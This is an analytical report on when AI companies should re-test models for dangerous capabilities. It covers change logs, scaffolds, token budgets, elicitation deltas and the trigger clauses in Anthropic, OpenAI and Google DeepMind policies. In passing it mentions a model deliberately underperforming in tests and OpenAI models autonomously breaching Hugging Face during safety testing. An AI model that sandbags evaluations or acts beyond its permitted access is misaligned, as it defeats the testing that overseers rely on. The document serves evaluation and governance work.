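### A change log with three outcomes

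To track these changes, a company can keep a log with an entry for every version of the system that people use. Each entry should record:

- the weights, using a checksum (a short code calculated from the file, which changes if the file does)
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions the model receives, and any guidance documents the scaffold loads
- the tools
- the permissions, such as internet access and which actions need human approval
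- the memory, meaning whatever carries over from one task to the next
- the scaffold version, including how it divides up tasks, calls other models and chooses between answers

The log entry should also include the test-time compute budget, which can change the score too. Several of these details come from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who list the parts of a scaffold in their analysis of a public leaderboard for agents. The log should also record any tools an agent writes and keeps. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, stores scaffolds as versioned files but doesn't record whether an agent's reach expanded during a run.

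The company can then sort each change. It can ignore a change that has no effect on what the model reads or does, or that the last full assessment already covered. It should go straight to a full assessment if the change adds a kind of knowledge or ability that the screening test has no tasks for, because a reassuring screening result would mean nothing. Everything else gets a screening test. For the hypothetical company with the software-writing model, the results might look like this:

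| Part of the system | Ignore | Screen | Fully assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Moving the same file to new servers | Fine-tuning on customer-service chats | Fine-tuning on reports of security flaws |
| System prompt | Friendlier tone | New advice on planning long tasks | Expert guidance on a dangerous skill |
| Tools | A tool the last assessment included | A new general-purpose tool, or a much shorter list of tools | Control of laboratory equipment |
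| Permissions | An extra approval step | Internet access | Permission to fine-tune the model |
| Memory | Saved display settings | Notes carried between tasks | A database of restricted research |
| Scaffold | Better error logs | A new way of dividing up tasks | The ability to write tools and keep them |

No fine-tune belongs in the "ignore" column, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Other entries can move into that column once a full assessment has covered them. For example, if the assessment included internet access, the company can ignore a later product that adds the same access.

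Each screening test has to compare the current system with the baseline, not with the previous version. Ten scaffold updates that each add two break-ins would take the company's model from its January score of 25 to 45, past the alarm threshold of 40. If the company compared each version only with the one before, each change would look too small to act on.

### Adding code execution to a chat model

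Suppose the same company also offers its model as a chat assistant that can only produce text. In April the company adds a tool that runs Python code on an isolated computer with no internet access. The weights stay the same, but three parts of the log change. The model has a new tool and permission to run code, and the scaffold now feeds the output back to the model so that it can correct its mistakes.

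The right response to a change depends on which danger is being assessed. The model already had a command line in the January hacking test. If the new product gives users nothing beyond what that test allowed, the old result still applies, and the company can ignore the change when assessing hacking.

The January biology test, however, was a set of written questions that the model answered without tools. Code execution might help with calculations or data analysis, and the results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that tools can raise scores a lot on hard questions. So the company runs 20 short biology problems with the new tool and compares the results with January's. If the score rises from 9 to 10, the company records the result and releases the product, but if it rises to 15, the company orders a full biology assessment. Choosing a cutoff between those scores is a statistical question,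 because scores on 20 problems vary by chance.

In May the company lets the tool connect to the internet. This changes its permissions, so the company needs to add a log entry and run another screening test. That test should also cover hacking, unless the January testers had internet access. If the company later connects the assistant to specialised software for designing proteins, the company should go straight to a full biology assessment, because the 20 short problems don't involve protein design and wouldn't measure what the model could do with the software.

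### When the scaffold changes every day

Engineers may reasonably object that they change the scaffold every day and that most changes do nothing. In Dan and colleagues' study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of task explained 32%. A rule that stopped work after every edit would waste a lot of time, and people would probably find ways around it.

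But most changes need only a line in the log, which ordinary version-control software can write automatically. The company can then screen the accumulated changes overnight or once a week. With 20 break-ins at up to $20 each, a screening run costs at most $400, or $12,000 for a month of nightly runs. If the score jumps, the company can check the log to see what has changed since the last run. I think this answers the objection for most changes, as long as the screening test is any good.

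A comparison can miss a change if it reports only a total score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. With a new scaffold, an agent might fail three easy break-in tasks it used to solve and solve three hard ones it used to fail, so the company should compare results task by task. The company should also include tasks that the baseline model fails, since a model that already solves nearly everything has little room to show a gain.

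Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialist one sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. The pass rate would stay the same, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 100 times as many attempts. The screening test should therefore record the cost per solved task.

A company with several models should also screen each of them, because a scaffold that has no effect on one model could have a large effect on another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds' scores differed by only 4.8 points, but one model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the scaffold, while another showed no detectable effect.

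### Changes that never reach the log

The log covers only what the company runs. The company can also log fine-tunes that customers make through its own service. But customers who build their own scaffolds can change them without telling anyone, and a customer may find a better design than the company's testers did.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media for new techniques. If a published scaffold does unusually well, a developer can run its own model in it and treat the result as it would any other screening result. This won't help with private scaffolds, and a capable attacker has good reason to keep theirs private.

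A company that releases a model's weights can't log later changes or withdraw the model, so it has to test for likely modifications before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that this testing should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to estimate what an attacker could achieve with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

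That is a demanding test, but it covers only the methods available in August 2025. Someone can still download the same weights and apply a better fine-tuning method or scaffold from 2026. The company can repeat the test to find out how dangerous the model has become, but it can no longer withhold the weights.

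## Re-testing an unchanged model when elicitation improves

A change log doesn't help when the product hasn't changed but the original score was too low. This usually happens because the testers gave the model poor instructions, stopped it too early or didn't train it for the task.

### Why the first score is often too low

Weak prompts and scaffolds are the easiest problem to fix. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from real ones. A spurious failure has an easy, general fix. For example, the model refuses the task, or submits an answer without checking it with plenty of tokens left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR advises testers to fix spurious failures or count them as successes, and to count any real failures they can't fix as failures. It described this advice as reasoned guesswork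 and had not yet run a full evaluation that way.

Better scaffolds also keep appearing after a model is tested, partly because newer models can write them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote for itself, while scaffolds written by stronger models added 31 points on one platform. Different scaffolds fixed different errors. Between them, they fixed 97% of the mistakes the model made without a scaffold, more than any single scaffold did, so even a much improved score may not be the model's limit.

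Fine-tuning is harder to allow for, because the most dangerous version of a model may not exist when testers assess it. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk when they don't train and test versions specialised in a dangerous skill. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

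Small shortfalls can also compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine features of a test, each of which lets the model reach 95% of its best performance. If the losses multiply, the model reaches only 0.95^9, or 63%, of its best. This is only a rough guide because real losses interact, and a strong scaffold, for example, may make up for a weak prompt.

### What happened when AISI raised the caps

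The best evidence on computing budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its researchers studied test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Testers usually limit this by capping the number of tokens the model can use.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct, and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary.

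| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical token budget | Raised cap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 hard mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 programming tasks | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
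| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on programming are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks, but it measures that gain from a baseline of 1 million tokens.

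McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, which bring the total to 12 models. One test has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must exploit a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models that took it were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens, and according to AISI, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million.

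AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes joint work with Irregular, a security-testing company. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

How much of this would help an attacker depends on whether they can tell if an attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a real user, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, and a real user wouldn't know which one to pick. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so the hacking results probably apply better to real misuse.

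A score that stops rising under one way of using a model's budget can still rise under another. HealthBench scores barely rose with longer attempts, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The same split added only 3 points on FrontierMath and made some of the newest models perform slightly worse.

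Larger budgets don't always improve results. When METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on software tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more money improved results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but not on BOTS v1, which tests defenders' skills. On BOTS, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the key clue.

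### How caps hide the speed of progress

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher token budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. At the midpoints of these ranges, the best available model's horizon would grow about fivefold in six months at the lower budget and about sixteenfold at the higher one. A company that set its testing schedule from the lower-budget trend would wait too long between tests.

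The trend steepens because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI found that agents needed thousands of tokens for work a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and only the newest models have a chance of solving those.

The direction of this result is more certain than the 14-hour figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably involves some extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. At the time, AISI wrote that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

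Researchers disagree somewhat about why newer models gain more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks, solve them more reliably, and on most benchmarks improve faster once they start succeeding. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Either way, a budget cap that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

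### Measuring the elicitation delta

As a formula, with the model and tasks held fixed, the elicitation delta is:

delta = score(model, new method) − score(model, old method)

Better elicitation can greatly raise an unchanged model's score. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a programming benchmark with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. But when METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5, the result barely changed.

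To routinely measure how much new elicitation methods change results, a company can keep a fixed panel of older models and the tasks, scaffold and settings it used to assess them, then retest the panel whenever a better method appears. AISI did something similar when it compared Claude Mythos Preview with models as old as GPT-4o on The Last Ones. It gave most models up to 100 million tokens but stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million, so the comparison doesn't show what those two would have done with more.

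The company should first repeat the old method on one panel model to check that the model still gets roughly the old score. If it doesn't, something else in the test has changed. The company should also develop the new method on separate practice tasks, as METR's guidelines recommend. Otherwise, the change in score may only be the result of tuning the scaffold to the test.

Re-running only the failed tasks saves money but inflates the measured gain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers re-ran its failures with 10 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the original budget as 2 million. Some of that rise could come from the second try, since a model that fails by chance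 may succeed the next time on the same budget. Re-running the failures at 2 million tokens as well would separate the effect of the second try from that of the larger budget.

A large delta on the panel should trigger new tests of every model the company assessed with the old method. Suppose the hypothetical company's panel contains its January model and two older ones, and a new method raises their scores by 13, 6 and 2 break-ins. The company can add the largest delta, 13, to the old score of each model outside the panel. A model that scored 33 could now score 46, which is above the alarm at 40, so the company re-tests it immediately. A model that scored 12 can wait for its next scheduled test.

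Re-testing only works if somebody recorded the old elicitation method. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full-text papers they checked on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Companies' reports have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared eight AI companies and found descriptions of elicitation methods from only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

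A model may also deliberately hold back in tests, and running it again with the same method would not reveal this.

### Separating a better model from a better method

In July the company finishes a new model and tests it with the new method. The new model solves 50 break-ins, twice the January model's original score of 25. To find out how much of the rise comes from the new model, the company runs both models under both methods.

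| | Old method | New method | Elicitation delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January model | 25 | 38 | 13 |
| July model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Improvement from the model | 5 | 12 | |

Of the 25 additional break-ins, 5 come from using the new model with the old method, and 13 come from using the new method with the old model. The other 7 appear only when the company combines the two, because the new model makes better use of the new method. AISI's results suggest that such interactions are common. On FrontierMath, for instance, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones as the budget grew.

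The split doesn't affect the safety decision for the July model, since 50 is past the alarm whatever the cause, but it does affect what else the company should test. The company's older assessments would still be valid if the whole rise had come from the model, but at least half of it came from the method, so they aren't. The July model also gained more than any model in the panel, so the company should add it to the panel before estimating the next delta.

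Each row of the table has to describe a single set of weights. AISI received two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Someone who compared an old test of the first version with a new test of the second could attribute the improvement to better elicitation when it came from a better model.

### Choosing a budget

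Evaluators can keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way, by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. If the curve flattens early, a single score is enough. But METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, notes that this measure is undefined if the curve never flattens. Guessing where it will flatten is also risky. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that researchers working on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, were sure that scores would soon level off and were surprised when the scores kept rising.

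The other option is to match the budget to what a particular attacker could afford. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers also differ in technical skill and subject knowledge, so matching the budget accounts for only some of the differences between them. A criminal group with little money but a very good scaffold could do better than a rich group with a poor scaffold.

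When setting a trigger, it helps to ask how much an attacker would have to spend to reach the alarm. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds 3 break-ins to the January model's score. Going from 25 to the alarm at 40 takes five doublings, which raises the budget from $20 to $640 per attempt. Many criminals could pay $640 to break into a business, so the company can't rely on the score it got at $20. If the alarm were fifteen doublings away, the cost would be about $655,000 per attempt, and the company might reasonably worry only about governments. That cost would fall as tokens became cheaper, so the company would have to recalculate it even if the model and method stayed the same.

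Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high because small budgets produce few successes. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the model wastes tokens on hopeless attempts. The budget at the lowest point is efficient for testers, but an attacker who wants to get into one particular network may be willing to pay far more, so it isn't a safe ceiling.

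The company can report the whole curve of performance against test-time compute instead of choosing a single number. Brown proposes this in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and argues that companies should update their safety frameworks for realistic high-compute use. A low cap is still useful for comparing models over time. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for this reason, while acknowledging that the limit understates what the models can do.

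### What stronger elicitation costs

A high token budget can cost less than it sounds. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. The hypothetical company would pay much more at $640 per attempt, up to $320,000 for five attempts at each of its 100 break-ins. An attacker has to pay for only one target, so a budget that an attacker can easily afford may be too expensive for testers.

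One long run can supply several points on the curve. *Beyond Success Rate* takes completed runs and works out which would have succeeded under a lower limit. This uses much less compute than doing separate runs at every budget. But METR warns that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, so the company should check a few of the lower points with real runs.

Staff time and model access may be harder to get than money for compute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers are getting far less time with models before release, and that soaring compute costs are limiting their work. Strong elicitation can also be dangerous. The article describes how OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during safety testing, so a thorough hacking test also requires containing the model.

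Underestimating a model usually does more harm than an unnecessary re-test, because people can misuse the model for months before anyone corrects the score. But not every model needs the most expensive method. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could take it across a capability threshold. If a gain of that size would take a model past the alarm level, the company should pay for the larger budget and, if attackers could fine-tune the model, for task-specific training as well. A model that would still fall well short can stay on the cheaper test until the panel shows a larger gain.

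## Writing a trigger on capability: what AI companies have committed to

After deciding which changes matter, a company has to write a rule that its staff will follow when they are rushing to release something. The hypothetical company can use a single number, 40 break-ins out of 100, because it worries about one danger, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic need rules that cover several dangers and models they haven't built yet. All three once set their triggers at multiples of effective compute. They now rely mostly on terms like "material" and "significantly more capable", which someone has to interpret.

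Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest of the three policies. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026 and may have revised it since. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that Google had raised security for three types of dangerous capability, though that concerns how well Google protects a model, not when it tests one.

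OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest, and most of it dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August, after finding that an upcoming model might have reached its highest threshold for hacking, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it plans to change the framework. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for EU and California rules.

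### What starts a check

Google DeepMind has the most systematic routine. It does a full assessment, which it calls a "critical capability assessment", before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. When a later round of post-training ends, staff run a "material capability change assessment" on versions of the model from that round. They compare each version's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that had a full assessment.

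A material gain in capability requires another full assessment only if Google DeepMind believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Staff may run shortened versions of their danger tests to help decide.

Suppose the hypothetical company adopts this rule and spends April training its model to design better web pages. The model improves a lot on general coding benchmarks, so the gain is material. Its results on the 20 screening break-ins don't change, so the company can reasonably skip the full assessment. Without the second condition, it would have to spend weeks testing for a danger that the training probably didn't affect.

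The rule works less well when the gain is narrow. If the company instead trains the model on reports of security flaws, the model's general benchmark scores might barely change. Because the shortened danger tests are optional, staff could then decide that nothing material had changed without running a single break-in. A reviewer who looked at the training data might notice the problem, but making the 20 break-ins compulsory would be safer.

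OpenAI starts from the danger instead of the training run. Its policy applies whenever a new deployment, or a change to an existing one, could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's written account of how its protections reduce a particular risk. The policy gives four examples of what it covers:

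- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features
- an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

OpenAI puts everything covered through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen in advance as signs of danger. If the results leave doubt, an internal committee can order a "deep dive", which might include expert probing or laboratory studies.

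The example about incremental updates is hard to apply because OpenAI has to know about the large gain before the policy calls for the tests that would measure it. According to a footnote, if OpenAI fine-tunes, distills or compresses a model it has already found to be below its "High" threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. So Google DeepMind checks first and then decides whether the change matters, while OpenAI needs a reason to check. Routine product testing may often provide that reason, but is less likely to for a skill that ordinary customers don't use.

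Anthropic's rule is mainly about publishing risk analyses. Every three to six months, the company issues a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It must also publish an analysis between reports if it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of those two kinds than any model it has analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

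A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy doesn't require the results to be new. Anthropic could reprint January's scores in July if it thought they still applied. Having to defend old scores in public every few months probably encourages re-testing, but a company that wants a testing schedule would need to add one.

Risk Reports can also leave out recent improvements. Since July, they have been allowed to describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic improves a model just after that cutoff, and the gain is too small to require a separate analysis, the improvement may not appear in a report for about seven months, because the current report comes out a month later and the next one six months after that. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance so that it could hold the reports to a high standard without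 adding very recent developments at short notice.

The 30-day limit for internal models starts when Anthropic determines that a model poses greater risks, not when staff start using it. A company could therefore take three months to determine this and still comply. Anyone borrowing this clause should probably count the 30 days from first internal use.

Microsoft's six-monthly test and Magic's threshold of 50% on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark left less to interpretation, because anyone can check a date or a score. But a model crosses Magic's threshold only once. If a later update raises the score from 55% to 80%, Magic's rule doesn't trigger another test.

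### How large a change counts

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't give a number for how large a change must be to matter. The hypothetical company's model scored 25 in January. One manager might call five more break-ins a material gain, and another might wait for 15. Both could defend their choice under any of the three policies.

The companies are clearer about the baseline. Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains add up until they become material. Anthropic's rule has the same effect, because updates it hasn't analysed publicly don't become part of the baseline.

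But Anthropic compares a new model with all the models it has analysed, so only a model that beats the best of them requires a separate analysis on release. Suppose the hypothetical company has analysed a large model that solves 50 break-ins and a small one that solves 20. If an update lets the small model solve 45, the company can leave the analysis until its next regular report. This is sensible if both models have the same safeguards, because an attacker would do better with the large one. But if the small model has weaker safeguards, the update could matter a great deal.

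Under OpenAI's general rule, whether a model needs new tests depends on whether a Safeguards Report already covers the threshold that the model might reach. The rule doesn't specify an earlier version to compare the model with. For each danger, OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High threshold, and also during development at the Critical threshold. Once OpenAI has approved safeguards for a model at High, an update could make it much more capable without giving it a plausible chance of reaching Critical. The general rule wouldn't require new tests for that update, even though OpenAI may have approved the safeguards with a weaker model in mind.

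Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind builds a safety buffer into its current trigger clause. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. A buffer should depend on the timing of the next test, as this one does, but the published framework doesn't give its size or the rate of progress it assumes.

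After a model sets off the alarm, Google DeepMind may also update the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. At the hypothetical company, managers might raise the alarm from 40 to 50 after a model scores 41. That could be correct, since experts who study the model may find that 41 was nowhere near dangerous. But managers might also raise the alarm just because they want to release the model. The rule should at least require them to write down the evidence for the change and recalculate whether the remaining 10 break-ins are enough of a buffer until the next test.

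### Changes that leave the weights alone

The three policies differ most clearly on new scaffolds, because adding one involves no training run. Only OpenAI's policy plainly covers this case. An agent built on an existing model counts if it substantially advances the frontier, and significant new features count if they make the old reports inapplicable. A scaffold that raises an old model to the level of the best current one might not count as advancing the frontier, though it could still count under the general rule.

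Google DeepMind tries to account for scaffolds in advance. It aims to run its danger tests with suitable scaffolding and test-time compute, so that the results apply to systems people will probably build with the model. If it predicts those systems well, a later scaffold needs no new test. If someone invents a much better scaffold, the framework allows more frequent testing and learning from use after release, but it doesn't list a new scaffold as an event that starts the comparison.

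Under Anthropic's policy, the company would normally not assess a better scaffold for a public model until the next Risk Report, because the rule for separate analyses applies when it deploys a model. The rule for internal models is broader and depends on the risks a model could pose. Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A scaffold that made such research possible could therefore bring an old model into scope without any change to its weights. This kind of trigger is useful because a company can more easily see how its staff use a model than measure the model's ability.

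The table applies the rules to three changes the hypothetical company might face.

| Whose rule | Fine-tuning on reports of security flaws | A better scaffold for the released model | An outsider publishes a better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Comparison after training, then a full assessment if the gain is material and undermines the case for acceptable risk | No specific trigger | No specific trigger |
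| OpenAI | Tests if the gain is unexpectedly large or a new threshold is plausible | Tests if it substantially advances the frontier or a new threshold is plausible | Reviews its evaluations "as needed" |
| Anthropic | Separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than all those analysed | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report |
| Microsoft | Test within six months | Test within six months | Test within six months |
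| Magic | Full evaluations if the score passes 50% | Full evaluations if the score passes 50% with the new scaffold | Full evaluations only if someone re-runs the benchmark and the score passes 50% |

The last column is the weakest for every company except Microsoft. OpenAI comes closest to a specific commitment. To try to match what a capable attacker could get out of a model, it uses the best available scaffolds, the strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound and says it monitors new elicitation techniques. But when a better technique appears, it promises only to reassess its evaluations as needed. It doesn't set a deadline or say how good a technique has to be before it re-tests released models. OpenAI could make the promise specific by measuring the elicitation delta on a panel of older models, and re-testing whenever the delta was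 large enough to take another model past its alarm.

### Who decides

OpenAI refers unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the policy covers a model, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. This process works for the cases that reach the group, but an update that nobody considers unusual may never be referred.

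At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also shares an unredacted copy with at least 200 employees.

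Google DeepMind's trigger clause lets the company decide whether a gain is material and whether it undermines the case for acceptable risk, but doesn't name a person or committee to make those judgements. A footnote lets "the appropriate governance function" approve some low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, without a full assessment.

All these people work for or oversee the company that wants to release the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports for making the company more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic does hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can easily check whether a report came out within six months, but the policy limits this review to procedure, so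 it probably wouldn't settle whether Anthropic was right to call a model only slightly more capable.

One remedy is to record decisions not to test. If staff conclude that an update isn't material, they can log the baseline score, the new score and who made the decision. An outsider could later see whether the company had skipped testing after a 2-point gain or a 12-point one. Without that record, the outsider sees only the changes the company thought important.

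### Triggers on the speed of progress

Anthropic also has a threshold for how fast AI is improving overall. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

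Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows about 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

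A fixed interval between evaluations is based on an assumed rate of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, models improve as much in six months as they used to in a year, and a safety buffer that was wide enough at the old rate may be too narrow.

Meeting Anthropic's threshold makes the models concerned "highly capable" under the policy, but it doesn't automatically start a new round of tests. A Risk Report that covers such a model needs an external review if Anthropic has redacted information important for judging the risk.

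Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that the model itself had not met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. Without the word "expect", the policy would have counted only what Anthropic observed in its current models, and the company could have waited.

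Even experts with good access can disagree about whether a threshold like this has been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with extensive non-public data agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

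Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and again in July. The July revision excludes cases where AI's help only keeps progress from slowing, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This exclusion does little harm when scheduling tests, since if capability is still growing at the old rate, the old interval still covers the same amount of progress.

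OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement also includes a measure of speed. A company meets it if AI produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks. Three months at that pace would produce about three new generations before anyone could confirm that the pace had lasted, so the speed measure would be a poor trigger on its own. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent.

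Google DeepMind's trigger clause sets no rate, but the company may use evidence of how much AI speeds up its own research to judge whether a model has reached its thresholds for automated research. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. The same reasoning wouldn't work for hacking or weapons, where an outsider may try much harder than the company's testers.

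### The case for fixed numbers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded companies' policies in December 2025 on how often they required evaluations. It recommended that each policy specify both a fixed time period and a fixed increase in training compute after which a new evaluation is required. The grades came before Google DeepMind's current framework and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, but the recommendation still applies. Anthropic now has a fixed period for publishing, while the trigger clauses of Google DeepMind and OpenAI specify neither a period nor a compute increase.

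For a model already in service, re-testing after a set increase in compute is less useful than re-testing after a set period, because it misses gains from better scaffolds and small rounds of reinforcement learning. The time trigger eventually catches these gains if the company re-tests with current tools and elicitation methods. Using both triggers makes sense because each is easy to check and neither depends on someone deciding that a gain is "material".

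Anthropic used to have both, and of the three companies, it gives the most detailed reasons for moving away from fixed numbers. When it loosened its rules in October 2024, it explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be far more cautious than the danger requires. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Because research can make specific methods outdated, it dropped a rule that elicitation should use 1% of a model's training compute. The three-month interval had also led to rushed testing.

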